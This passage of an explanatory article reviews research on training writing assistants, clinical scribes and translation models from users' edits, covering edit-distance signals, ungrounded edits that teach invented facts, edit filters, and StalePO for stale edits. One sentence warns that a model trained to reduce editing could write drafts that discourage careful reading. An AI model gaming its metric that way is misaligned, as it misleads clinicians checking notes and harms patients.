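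Edit distance may also be a poor signal to learn from. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave writing assistants different subsets of a user's true preferences and checked whether more accurate preferences led to less editing. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the correlation between accuracy and edit distance was −0.43, only a moderate tendency in the expected direction. The distance varied a lot even between texts written from the same preferences. The simulated user also left acceptable drafts alone, so a draft that met 65% of the preferences could have an edit distance of zero, the same as one that met them all.

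### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, used Gao and colleagues' summaries and emails, with the model Qwen3 32B acting as the user. Two versions of this user each produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. The "strong" user made full edits, while the "weak" user made partial edits by applying a random selection of the preferences each time. Each trained model then handled 200 new requests, all from the strong user.

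The summary results broadly fit the theory, since SFT worked much better on the strong user's edits than on the weak user's. The size of that difference is uncertain, because SFT's results with the weak user's edits varied a lot across three runs. The combined loss, which also uses the drafts, did well with both users' edits.

Training on the same drafts could also do harm. On the strong user's summaries, DPO alone did worse than no training at all. Compared with SFT, adding the drafts either cut the editing of those summaries by about 60% or doubled it, depending on the loss. Poor coverage could explain DPO's failure, but Misra and colleagues didn't measure coverage, so a developer couldn't have used the theorem to predict it.

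They then repeated the test with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user, without retraining the assistants. The table gives the average edit cost, again relative to the draft's length, with the user who supplied the training edits in brackets:

| Training | Summaries (strong) | Summaries (weak) | Emails (strong) | Emails (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| SFT | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
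| DPO | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both losses | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

DPO again did worse than no training in one case, and it lost its earlier advantage over SFT on the weak user's summaries. The combined loss again did best on summaries and slightly worse than SFT on the weak user's emails. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have chosen its settings badly. They picked the settings that best predicted a separate set of 200 edits, which may not be the settings that lead to the least editing.

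### Letting new edits choose the model

A developer who can't tell in advance which loss will work can train several models and compare them in use. Misra and colleagues did this with a bandit algorithm, a program that balances trying each option against using the one that has worked best so far. It tries the SFT, DPO and combined models once each. For every later request it uses the model with the lowest score:

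score = average edit cost so far − α√(ln t ÷ N)

Here t is the number of the current request, N is the number of times the program has used that model, and α controls how much the program experiments. The subtracted part is larger for models with few trials, so the program doesn't drop a model after one bad result.

In the first test, the bandit's average costs were 0.28 and 0.44 for summaries and 0.42 and 0.37 for emails, with the strong user's result listed first in each pair. It avoided DPO's failure on summaries but never matched the best single model, partly because it sent some requests to worse ones. Its largest gap to the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined loss, so its added complexity barely improved the worst case.

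The bandit has an advantage for a developer who doesn't want to keep new drafts. It needs only the edit cost from each request, so the software can delete the draft after calculating that number. But two of the three models it chose from had been trained on stored drafts.

### Retraining on final versions

Final versions alone may be enough if the developer keeps retraining. In an appendix, Misra and colleagues analyse a cycle in which users edit the current model's drafts, SFT trains a new model on the final versions, and users then edit the new model's drafts. The training never uses the drafts directly, but users start each round with better drafts than in the last.

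Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from the ideal by at most 1 − γ. If the distance is 0.4 and γ is 0.5, it falls to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. The sampling error has to shrink too, so in this example each round needs about four times as many edits as the one before. A developer who starts with 1,000 edits would need roughly 4,000, then 16,000. Misra and colleagues proved that the model's average shortfall approaches zero, but did not test the cycle in an experiment.

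The proof depends on γ being above zero, so users must have some chance of fixing everything. If doctors always overlook a missing allergy, the final versions will omit it too, and retraining on them won't teach the model to include it. Stored drafts wouldn't help either, since they would also omit the allergy. The simulated weak user avoids this problem because it chooses at random which preferences to apply, so it eventually applies every one.

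### What a study with people would have to test

Misra and colleagues call for a study with human users. Such a study would first have to measure how thoroughly people edit, since this largely determines whether the edited text is enough on its own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Their edits were so rare and small that the researchers dropped their plan to analyse edit distance and recorded only whether a writer had changed anything. This may be because the paragraphs were already good or because the writers were weak editors.

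Some people also edit more thoroughly than others. When participants in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* didn't know who had written an abstract, they changed about 63 fewer characters on average in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones, but participants with doctorates changed more in the AI-generated ones. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners editing audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. The beginners could miss subtle inaccuracies or stick to the draft's wording. A developer who used edits from a mixed group would be training on the work of both strong and weak editors, which Misra and colleagues did not try.

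Simulated users can be misleading in other tasks too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform in style, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Neither study involved editing, but both suggest that relying on one or two simulated editors is risky.

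The existing human checks are small. Gao and colleagues asked three people to edit 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from a model that knew the true preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the other model's. But the researchers had told the editors which preference to apply, so the result doesn't show whether CIPHER could discover what someone wants.

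Asking people what they want may not settle this. In an experiment with 50 participants, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found that people ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting help with a draft, but it had no effect on their choices. Predictions based on their stated reasons were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their behaviour. The gap is small, and the study looked at when people want help, not how they like to write. But CIPHER relies on users to correct its descriptions of their preferences, so the result is a reason to check whether they can recognise a wrong description.

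A useful study would randomly assign people to models trained on final versions alone, on drafts and final versions together, or in repeated rounds on new final versions. It would follow their ordinary work long enough to see whether they edit less, and it should also measure whether they like the results. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who preferred to write alone were more concerned about the lack of originality in AI drafts than about the effort of editing, and edit distance doesn't measure originality.

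Someone would also have to check the final versions for remaining errors. An unread note gets no edits, so a model trained to reduce editing could do so by writing drafts that discourage careful reading.

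## When do edits teach a model the wrong lesson?

Misra and colleagues' theory assumes that people tend to edit towards the text an ideal model would write. But doctors have information that the software doesn't. If a doctor reads a blood result after the visit and adds it to the note, the note becomes better for the patient. The model had no way to produce that sentence, though, and training on it can do harm.

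Daniel Jeong, Yewon Byun and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins University and the scribe company Abridge, estimated in *Actionable Feedback* that just over 45% of notes contain an ungrounded edit, meaning a clinical change that the scribe model's input doesn't support. They used a language model to compare the drafts with the final versions for 30,000 anonymised encounters from a scribe in everyday use, covering more than 50 specialties. It flagged 57% of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 encounters and judged the flag correct in 80% of them, and the estimate is the product of the two percentages. Because the check was so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to about half, or higher if the language model missed some ungrounded edits.

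### How a correct addition teaches a model to invent

Suppose a patient complains of leg cramps and the doctor orders a potassium test. The model's draft note reads, "Leg cramps. Check potassium." The result arrives that afternoon, and the doctor changes the note to "Leg cramps, potassium 3.1. Start supplement." The signed note is correct, but SFT on it trains the model to write "potassium 3.1" from a transcript that contains no result.

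The model can't learn where the 3.1 came from, because nothing in the transcript predicts it. It can only learn that notes about leg cramps often include a potassium result. Let q be the share of training notes from such visits that include one, and p the probability that the model writes one. The average SFT loss for this choice is:

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Training loss is lowest when the model adds a test result as often as the doctors did. If doctors added a potassium result to 30% of the notes for patients with cramps, a model that has learned the pattern well will put one in about 30% of its drafts for new patients with cramps. The number will be one that was common in the training notes and will have nothing to do with the new patient. A doctor could easily miss the error because the number looks like an ordinary potassium level.

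If the doctor had read the result aloud during the visit and the draft had left it out, the same edit would be a good training example, because the model could lower its loss by copying the number from the transcript. The draft and the final version are the same in both cases, so a developer needs the transcript to tell the cases apart.

Preference optimisation doesn't avoid the problem. The draft was right to give no result, but a preference pair marks it as the worse text.

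Experiments on how models learn facts support this explanation. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied how many of the training examples contained facts the model didn't know. The model learned those examples slowly, and as it did, its tendency to state false things rose in proportion. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models start making confident false statements as soon as they start acquiring knowledge, and that fine-tuning them on new individuals quickly damages what they had learned about others. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that invented answers tend to resemble the responses in the unfamiliar training examples, much as the invented potassium levels would resemble real ones. These experiments mostly concern facts that a model must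 memorise, whereas a scribe is supposed to take its facts from the transcript.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, ran a closer test. Two medical students read 100 doctor-written summaries and marked statements that weren't supported by the hospital notes given to the model. Most of these weren't mistakes, since doctors often use information that is documented elsewhere or not at all. But when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the summaries, its new summaries averaged 2.60 unsupported or wrong statements. After they removed or replaced the marked statements in the training data, the average fell to 1.55. The model left out about as many key facts as before (3.73 per summary, versus 3.77). Both averages come from only 20 patients, but the difference is large for a change to 100 training examples.

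### Undoing the unsuitable edits

Marking those summaries and 100 model-written ones took each student 70 hours. *Actionable Feedback* describes an automatic method for edited drafts. A language model, GPT-5.5, receives the draft, the final version and the input. It first splits the changes into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change that has a single reason behind it. (The edit units in the Irvine study follow sentence boundaries, so one unit can combine changes made for different reasons.) GPT-5.5 then tags each atomic edit in three ways:

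- **Clinical or non-clinical:** a clinical edit changes the medical content, while a non-clinical edit changes only the format, grammar or wording.
- **Grounded or ungrounded:** the input supports a grounded edit. This tag applies only to clinical edits.
- **Global or personal:** most clinicians would make a global edit, while a personal edit reflects one clinician's habits.

The software then undoes any of the clinician's additions, deletions or replacements that the developer doesn't want to train on. The "grounded" filter undoes only ungrounded edits, and the "grounded and global" filter also undoes personal ones.

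Take the Keppra note again, and suppose the doctor said "500 milligrams" during the visit but never said "refractory focal". Suppose the doctor also abbreviated the last sentence. The filters would treat the three edits as follows:

| Atomic edit | Tags | Grounded filter | Grounded and global filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one pump" → "500 mg" | Clinical, grounded, global | Keep | Keep |
| "refractory focal" added | Clinical, ungrounded, global | Undo | Undo |
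| "Follow up in three months" → "F/u 3 mo" | Non-clinical, personal | Keep | Undo |

With the stricter filter, the training text becomes "Continue Keppra 500 mg BID for epilepsy. Follow up in three months." The model learns to get the dose right without learning to guess the type of epilepsy.

### Why the filter needs the draft

The signed Keppra note doesn't show that the doctor added "refractory focal" or that "F/u 3 mo" was once a full sentence, so someone with only the final version can't undo either edit.

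A developer without drafts can still look for unsupported statements by comparing the whole final version with the input. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) does this for discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised hospital records. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and similar items in the doctors' summaries appeared in the earlier notes. The researchers trained a model to rewrite unsupported sentences to match the notes. In one example, it removed two cough medicines that the notes didn't mention but kept the mention of the cough. Models trained on the rewritten summaries were more faithful to the notes than models trained on the originals or on a smaller set with the poorly supported summaries removed.

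So developers need the draft to restore what the editor changed and to separate the editor's habits from the model's, but they can remove unsupported facts without it. Checking the whole final version can also catch an invention in the draft that the doctor overlooked, which undoing edits would miss because the edit filter ignores sentences nobody changed. A developer who has the drafts could use both methods.

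Undoing an edit can also bring back a mistake. If the transcript has "one pump", nothing in the input supports the doctor's "500 mg", so the filter would restore "one pump" and train the model to write an unusable dose. In a case from the Irvine interviews, a nurse came into the room to discuss another patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe put it in the note. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians had to remove such material by hand. Because the order is in the transcript, a tagger might label the deletion unsupported and put the order back.

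It might be better to train the model to leave a gap in such cases, for example by writing "Keppra [dose unclear] BID". Kang and colleagues similarly suggest changing the answers in unfamiliar examples so that a model learns to say "I don't know". *Actionable Feedback* didn't test this.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes an approach that uses no human edits. A detector flags statements in a model's summary that the source doesn't support, such as "leg ultrasound negative". The model revises the summary and is then trained to prefer the more faithful version. This directly targets unsupported statements, but it gives the model no examples of what doctors choose to add, cut or reword.

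### What happened when researchers trained on the edits

Real edits to clinical notes aren't publicly available, so *Actionable Feedback* uses partly artificial ones based on 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III. Three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) read each patient's earlier notes and drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary written by the patient's doctor, first in content and then in style, so the added facts came from a doctor even though a model made the edits. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable.

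The researchers fine-tuned each model with SFT on its own edited drafts, either as they were or after filtering. They measured how well the new summaries matched the doctors' medical terms (on a scale from 0 to 1), what share of the claims the earlier notes supported, and how accurate each summary was overall (from 1 to 5). The table converts the accuracy scores back to that scale where the paper gives them from 0 to 1:

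| Model and training | Match with doctor's terms | Supported claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 0.229 | 86% | 2.32 |
| Gemma, raw edits | 0.359 | 80% | 2.14 |
| Gemma, grounded filter | 0.355 | 88% | 3.16 |
| Qwen, none | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
| Qwen, raw edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
| Qwen, grounded filter | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits raised Gemma's match with the doctors' terms by 0.130 but lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.45 points. Llama's accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. A developer who looked only at the first column would think training on raw edits had worked slightly better than filtering.

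The grounded filter kept nearly all of the improvement in medical terms and removed most of the harm. But Qwen's summaries got longer, from an average of 109 words without training to 220 with the filter and 280 with raw edits. If the number of claims grows with length, the filtered model's summaries have more than twice as many unsupported claims as the untrained model's, even though the percentages of unsupported claims are close, and summaries from the model trained on raw edits have about six times as many.

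Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions, with three judging each pair. They found the untrained model's summary better grounded than the raw-edit model's in eight. With the grounded filter, the trained model's summary was better in three cases, equal in six and worse in one. With the stricter filter, it was better in five, equal in one and worse in four. Ten admissions are too few to rank the two filters, but the result for raw edits agrees with the automatic scores.

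To see how complete the filtering has to be, the researchers removed different shares of the ungrounded edits from Qwen's training data. Its accuracy rose from 1.94 with none removed to 2.40 with half removed, 2.72 with three-quarters and 3.32 with all. Removing the last quarter produced over 40% of the total gain, so a tagger that misses only some ungrounded edits could lose much of the benefit.

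### How reliable the tags are

The tagger mislabels some edits. Its labels matched the experts' on 75% of edits for whether an edit was clinical and on 78% for whether it was grounded (for Gemma's drafts; the other two models were within three points). They matched on only 52% for whether an edit was global or personal. The sample had almost equal numbers of each, so random guessing would have done about as well. All three experts agreed with one another on only 64% of the same edits, so this distinction was hard for them too.

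The choice of tagger also affects the result. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering, Qwen's accuracy was about 2.85, better than with raw edits but clearly below the 3.32 it reached with GPT-5.5. One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 had also written the edits, and its own changes may have been easier for it to classify. GPT-5.5 would not have that advantage with real clinicians' edits.

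The artificial edits were also much heavier than most real ones. They lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, while physicians in the Davis pilot changed about 9% of the words in the median note. Ordinary edits add fewer facts, so training on them may do less damage. Some edits may count as ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks a note the doctor had read. But training on the doctors' own summaries lowered all three measures of faithfulness for all three models, so the harm doesn't depend on how GPT-5.5 imitated an editor.

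It's doubtful whether removing personal edits is worthwhile. For Qwen and Llama, the stricter filter gave the best faithfulness scores but a smaller improvement in medical terms, which suggests some of the edits it undid were useful.

Research on translation also gives reason for caution. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) trained models to correct machine translations from English into Sinhala, using professional post-edits as examples. In the literary texts, 49.5% of the post-edits were purely stylistic. After one small model, Gemma 3 1B, was trained on this set, its output had a translation edit rate (TER, where lower is better) of 25.85%, slightly worse than the 24.98% for the uncorrected machine translation. In a sample where every sentence needed an edit, the model left 71.5% unchanged and matched the human correction in only 4.0%. Filtering the mixed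 edits didn't solve the problem, but the filter dropped whole examples, so the experiment doesn't rule out undoing single edits instead. Training worked better on news and Wikipedia texts, where the edits were more consistent.

### Mistakes, haste and self-interest

Editors also introduce errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, examined French translations of research abstracts edited by two groups, one of language-technology researchers and the other of translators, linguists, students and teachers. The researchers made 417 changes in the annotated texts. Of these, 33 turned a correct translation into a wrong one and another 30 changed an error without properly fixing it, which together make up 15% of the changes. In the second group, 59 of 302 changes, or about 20%, had one of these two problems.

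When an editor introduces a mistake into a correct translation, SFT trains the model to copy the mistake, and preference optimisation also trains it to avoid the correct version. A check against the input can catch some of these errors. If a doctor accidentally changes "500 mg" to "50 mg", the new dose conflicts with the transcript, and the grounded filter should undo the edit.

Hurried fixes are harder to detect. Suppose a draft includes "Continue tacrolimus" even though the patient and doctor agreed to stop the drug. A doctor in a hurry may delete the sentence instead of correcting it. The deletion removes a real error, so the tagger could reasonably label the edit grounded. But if many doctors do this, the model learns to leave out decisions about drugs.

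Other edits serve the interests of the person or institution making them. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that a more detailed note allows more billing because it justifies the level of the visit. Another described recording how ill patients were so that reviewers would compare the hospital's actual death rate with an appropriate expected rate. A neurosurgeon made sure a note showed the weeks of physical therapy that an insurer requires before approving an operation.

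All of these additions may be true, and patients can benefit from them. But a model trained on enough of them could start to emphasise severity in every note, or mention physical therapy that nobody discussed. The grounded filter should undo additions that the transcript doesn't support, but it would keep a true detail that the doctor added because it pays better. The tagger might also label such an edit global, since most doctors in the same payment system would make it.

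### What a recorded reason would add

*Actionable Feedback* uses GPT-5.5 to infer why a clinician made an edit. The software could instead let the clinician pick a reason. Four choices would cover most of what Guo and colleagues heard: the draft was wrong, I know something that nobody said aloud, the note needs this for billing or legal reasons, or I prefer it this way.

A doctor who changes "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes" may be correcting a diagnosis the model overstated or being careful about liability. One clinician complained of saying "possibly" during a visit and getting a draft that presented the diagnosis as definite. Others add such words for legal protection. The two edits can look identical, and the transcript won't distinguish them if the doctor didn't discuss the cause aloud. The developer could tell them apart if the doctor recorded a reason for the edit.

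If doctors recorded the reasons for their edits, developers could also see which problems training can't fix. Several clinicians said they now describe a rash's location aloud when a patient points to it, because the microphone can't pick up a gesture. If a doctor adds "right arm" and records that the patient pointed, the developer knows the model lacked the information. The developer then needs to get that information into the input, perhaps by having the software ask where the rash is. Similarly, if doctors added many blood results, that would be a good reason to connect the scribe to the laboratory system.

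Asking doctors to explain their edits may not take much time. The notes in the Irvine sample averaged 3.6 edit units each, so at three seconds per reason, a doctor would spend about 11 extra seconds on a note. The software could ask only about clinical changes it can't find in the transcript, where the reason matters most.

It is less certain that the answers would be reliable. Guo and colleagues interviewed clinicians about their own habits and showed them standard examples of edits, so the study didn't measure what people would record while finishing a note. Someone in a hurry may choose the first option every time, and few people would want to record that they changed a note to increase a bill. One edit may also have several reasons. On average, clinicians mentioned about three of the study's four broad motives (accuracy, specialty detail, coding and legal needs, and a professional style).

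Recording the reason for an edit won't reveal an honest mistake either, because a doctor who types the wrong dose believes it is a correction. The doctor also may not know whether colleagues would make the same change. A developer could find out by comparing how different doctors edit similar drafts. A change made by one doctor in fifty is probably a personal habit, but if forty make it, the model probably needs either to learn it or to get more information from the software.

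## How long does a stored draft stay useful for training?

Even an accurate edit with a recorded reason can become a poor training example once the developer replaces the model. If a new scribe model already gets the Keppra dose right, it learns nothing from a doctor's change of "one pump" to "500 mg", and imitating the rest of the old model's note could make its writing worse.

Researchers in Amazon's translation team named this the stale preference problem in *StalePO*. Translation services like theirs handle millions of segments a month (a segment is typically a sentence or a short passage), and paying translators to correct a fresh set of drafts for every new model would cost too much. The edits they have are therefore corrections of older, weaker systems. The new model may already translate better than both the old draft and its correction in most respects, but not in all. Here is an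 invented example with scores out of 10:

| | Old draft | Translator's edit | New model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Fluency | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| House style | 3 | 8 | 5 |

If the new model imitates the edit, its style should improve, but its accuracy and fluency may fall towards 7. The developer wants it to learn only the style.

### Why the edited text resembles the old draft

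An editor correcting a draft usually keeps whatever is acceptable, even where they would have chosen other words. The Amazon researchers measured this on 24,220 English–Hindi edits, using translation edit rate (TER). The average TER was 0.426 between the old system's draft and the edited text, and 0.517 between the new model's translation and the same edited text. The edited text was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of segments and closer to the new translation in 23.7%.

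This comparison alone doesn't prove that the drafts influenced the translators, because the new model might write in a less typical way. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, made a more direct comparison between edited machine translations and translations that people wrote from scratch. He measured word variety by dividing the number of different words in each text by the total number of words. For English–German subtitles, variety was 10.9% lower in the machine output than in the human translations, and 3.9% lower in the edited versions, so editing had restored about two-thirds of the missing variety. In most of his comparisons, the edited texts also followed the grammatical patterns of the source language more closely than the human translations did.

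Toral attributes the lower variety in edited translations to the draft priming the translator. One weakness in his data is that, for the subtitles, professionals edited the drafts but volunteers may have written the from-scratch translations, so part of the difference could come from who did the work. But the edited texts had less variety in all six of his comparisons.

The choice of drafting model may also affect the final version. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) studied Italian translations of an excerpt from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* that professional literary translators had edited from three models' drafts. The edited version of the weakest model's draft was the least similar to the published human translation, with a BLEU score of 21.2 out of 100, compared with 25.3 and 25.7 for the other two.

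SFT can pass such habits on to a new model. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked expert translators to examine training examples for translation models. In 34.2% of the German–English examples and 40.4% of the English–Chinese ones, more than a fifth of the text was unnaturally literal. Models produced more natural translations when a language model had polished their training examples. A developer could try polishing old edits in the same way, but would have to check that this didn't remove the house style.

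### How StalePO trains on old edits

Let Δw and Δl be the changes in the log-probabilities of the final version and the draft. The DPO loss is the same whether Δw and Δl are +6 and +1 or −1 and −6. If the final version is worse than what the model already writes, the developer would prefer the second result.

StalePO, the Amazon team's method, adds three constraints. The first pushes the probability of both old texts down, and the draft's further than the final version's:

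preference term = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

Let r_w = βΔw and r_l = βΔl, with σ and β as in the DPO loss. Lowering the final version's probability reduces the first part of the preference term, and widening the gap between r_w and r_l increases the part that is subtracted. With β at 0.1, the preference term is 0.02 when Δw and Δl are +6 and +1, and −0.15 when they are −1 and −6. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the second result.

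This term comes from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They give the example of a model whose answers usually rate 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the better answer rates 8 and the worse one 6. Making the better answer more likely could still lower the model's quality.

Pushing two texts down doesn't determine which other texts become more likely, so the second constraint protects the model's own answer. Before training, the new model translates each source segment once. Let Δb be the later change in that translation's log-probability:

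anchor penalty = max(0, −Δb)

The penalty is 2 if the log-probability of the model's own translation falls by 2, and zero if it rises. *BAPO* (2024) introduced this penalty to keep models from losing knowledge while they learn individual users' preferences.

The third constraint applies at each token. A text's log-probability is a sum, so a rise of 2 at one word and a fall of 2 at another cancel out, even though the model has changed at both. StalePO therefore also compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, v, at every position t in a text y:

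K(y) = Σₜ Σᵥ π_ref(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × log[π_ref(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ÷ π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The inner sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if training has changed nothing at that position and positive otherwise, so changes at different positions can't cancel. The full method uses K in both r values:

r_w = β(Δw + αK(y_w)) and r_l = β(Δl + αK(y_l))

α, which was 0.25 in the main experiment, sets the strength of this constraint. If a text's log-probability has fallen by 6 and K is 4, the fall counts as only 5, so large departures from the model's original word choices count for less. The total loss is the preference term plus λ times the anchor penalty, with λ set to 1.

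### Results for Hindi and Turkish

The researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open model with about 15 times as many parameters as the largest models in the earlier comparisons of training with and without drafts. For Hindi, they used about 24,000 edits. A language model had selected these because the translator had replaced formal words with conversational ones, simplified passive sentences or corrected punctuation.

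Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked translations of 5,000 new segments for seven things: legal problems, markup, terminology, local formats, house style, accuracy and fluency. Amazon doesn't disclose the pass rates themselves, only how many percentage points they changed from the untrained model's:

| Training (English–Hindi) | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | Passed all seven checks |
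|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the edited text | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the per-token constraint | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with the anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Push both down | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Push both down, with the anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three constraints) | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

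SFT made the model more fluent but taught it little of the style the researchers had selected the edits for. None of the three constraints achieved much alone. Pushing both texts down and adding the anchor produced half of the full gain, so the per-token constraint is useful but not essential. All these figures come from one training run per method, and the researchers repeated only the translation of the test segments, so a second training run could give somewhat different results.

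Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points. Their scores for fluency and accuracy differed more from the automated checks, with fluency up 37.3 points and accuracy down 3.5. Most of the lost accuracy came from minor cases of text left untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. A company might accept that loss for better style on its website, but a hospital would want to know which words the model had left in English.

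For Turkish, the researchers used 10,000 unselected edits. StalePO raised the share of segments that passed every check by 4.6 points, and DPO lowered it by 0.2. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point this time. No human evaluation backs the Turkish figures. The smaller gain may be due to the unselected edits, the smaller training set or the new model's better starting point in Turkish.

### Old edits as the reference answer

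Developers often score a new model by comparing its output with a stored human version. If that version is an edited draft from an older system, a better translation can score lower because it differs from the old wording. For example, Amazon's house style requires a conversational Hindi spelling of the English word "enter", but the old edits use a formal Hindi word, so a model that follows the style guide loses points.

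The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of the Hindi models. A higher BLEU score and a lower TER are supposed to indicate a better translation:

| Training | BLEU | TER | Change in share passing all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 51.6% | – |
| SFT | 45.8 | 50.2% | +1.8 |
| DPO | 39.1 | 50.4% | −0.4 |
| StalePO | 36.4 | 53.5% | +14.9 |

A developer who relied on BLEU would choose SFT over StalePO. Some of StalePO's lower score could reflect its loss of accuracy, but the translators' judgments show that the model improved overall.

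Researchers noticed this problem with reference texts well before language models became the dominant tool for translation. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) trained a program to make machine translations sound more natural. People rated the results as better, but BLEU scores fell on some test sets. A reference's style can favour machine output written in the same style, so *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) explored paraphrased references as a remedy.

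Even a translation written from scratch may no longer be a reliable standard. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined how annotators at WMT, a yearly translation competition, ranked human references against machine translations. The references came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained an error, depending on the language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found human references in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs. If professional translations often fall short of the best systems, corrections of an outdated system's drafts probably do so more often.

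### When ordinary methods still work

DPO may still work on some old data, even though it failed in Amazon's tests. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model called Tülu on pairs of answers from two weaker models, marking the less weak model's answers as better. The weaker models averaged 45.8 and 34.3 on 11 tests, yet the training raised Tülu's average from 57.2 to 59.3. In another experiment, SFT on weak answers lowered a model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs containing the same answers raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

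So DPO can learn from the difference between two texts that are both worse than the model's own. Geng and colleagues had about 271,000 prompts for Tülu, with paired texts that differed widely in quality, whereas Amazon had 24,000 pairs of fairly similar texts. Amazon also used the same learning rate for every method, and DPO barely changed any of its seven results, so DPO may have needed a higher rate.

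Lowering the probability of both texts can be the wrong choice. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried it on pairs where a weaker model had written about 80% of the preferred answers, the score on a difficult test rose by up to 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for DPO. But when the preferred answers were a stronger model's revisions, the same method lowered the score by at least 1.1 points, while a related loss that raised the probability of the preferred answer improved it by up to 7.7.

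A developer therefore needs to know whether the old edits are still better than the new model's output, and in what respects. Reviewers could compare a few hundred of each without knowing which is which, scoring accuracy, fluency and style separately. If the edits are better in all three, ordinary SFT or preference training makes sense. If they are better only in style, a method like StalePO may help. If they are no longer better in any respect, the Amazon researchers acknowledge that their method gains nothing from training on them.

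Old edits also can't correct mistakes that only the new model makes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, warns that training on a fixed set of pairs may leave such errors largely untouched. The alternative is to collect new feedback continually. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on users' responses to the current version's suggestions. Releasing each new version and collecting responses to it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This works because programmers respond to suggestions within seconds. A translation company that has to pay for each correction can't replace its data that often.

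### Different lifetimes for different uses

A draft can still be useful for testing after it stops being useful for training. If a hospital has kept the transcript that led to "one pump", it can run each new scribe model on that transcript and check the dose. An auditor may also need the old drafts to find other notes with the same mistake, but can't use the old model's error rate to judge the new one.

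A draft doesn't become less useful to an investigation as the model that wrote it ages. Suppose Reid's trial takes place two years after the officer wrote the report, and Axon has replaced its model several times. The draft may be useless for training the current model, but it still shows whether "at" was there before the officer began editing. It may matter more by then, because Axon may no longer be able to run the old model. The draft stays useful to Reid's lawyer for as long as a court can hear a dispute about the report, regardless of the minimum retention period set by law. If the agency deleted drafts whenever Axon retired a model, it could lose this one before the trial.

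## Which rules require the original to be kept?

If Reid's case were in California, the police would have to keep the draft for as long as they kept the report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 (SB 524) on 10 October 2025, and its rules on AI-written police reports took effect on 1 January 2026. Few other laws mention AI drafts. Older rules for drug manufacturing and medical records protect earlier versions of a document, but usually only after someone has saved them.

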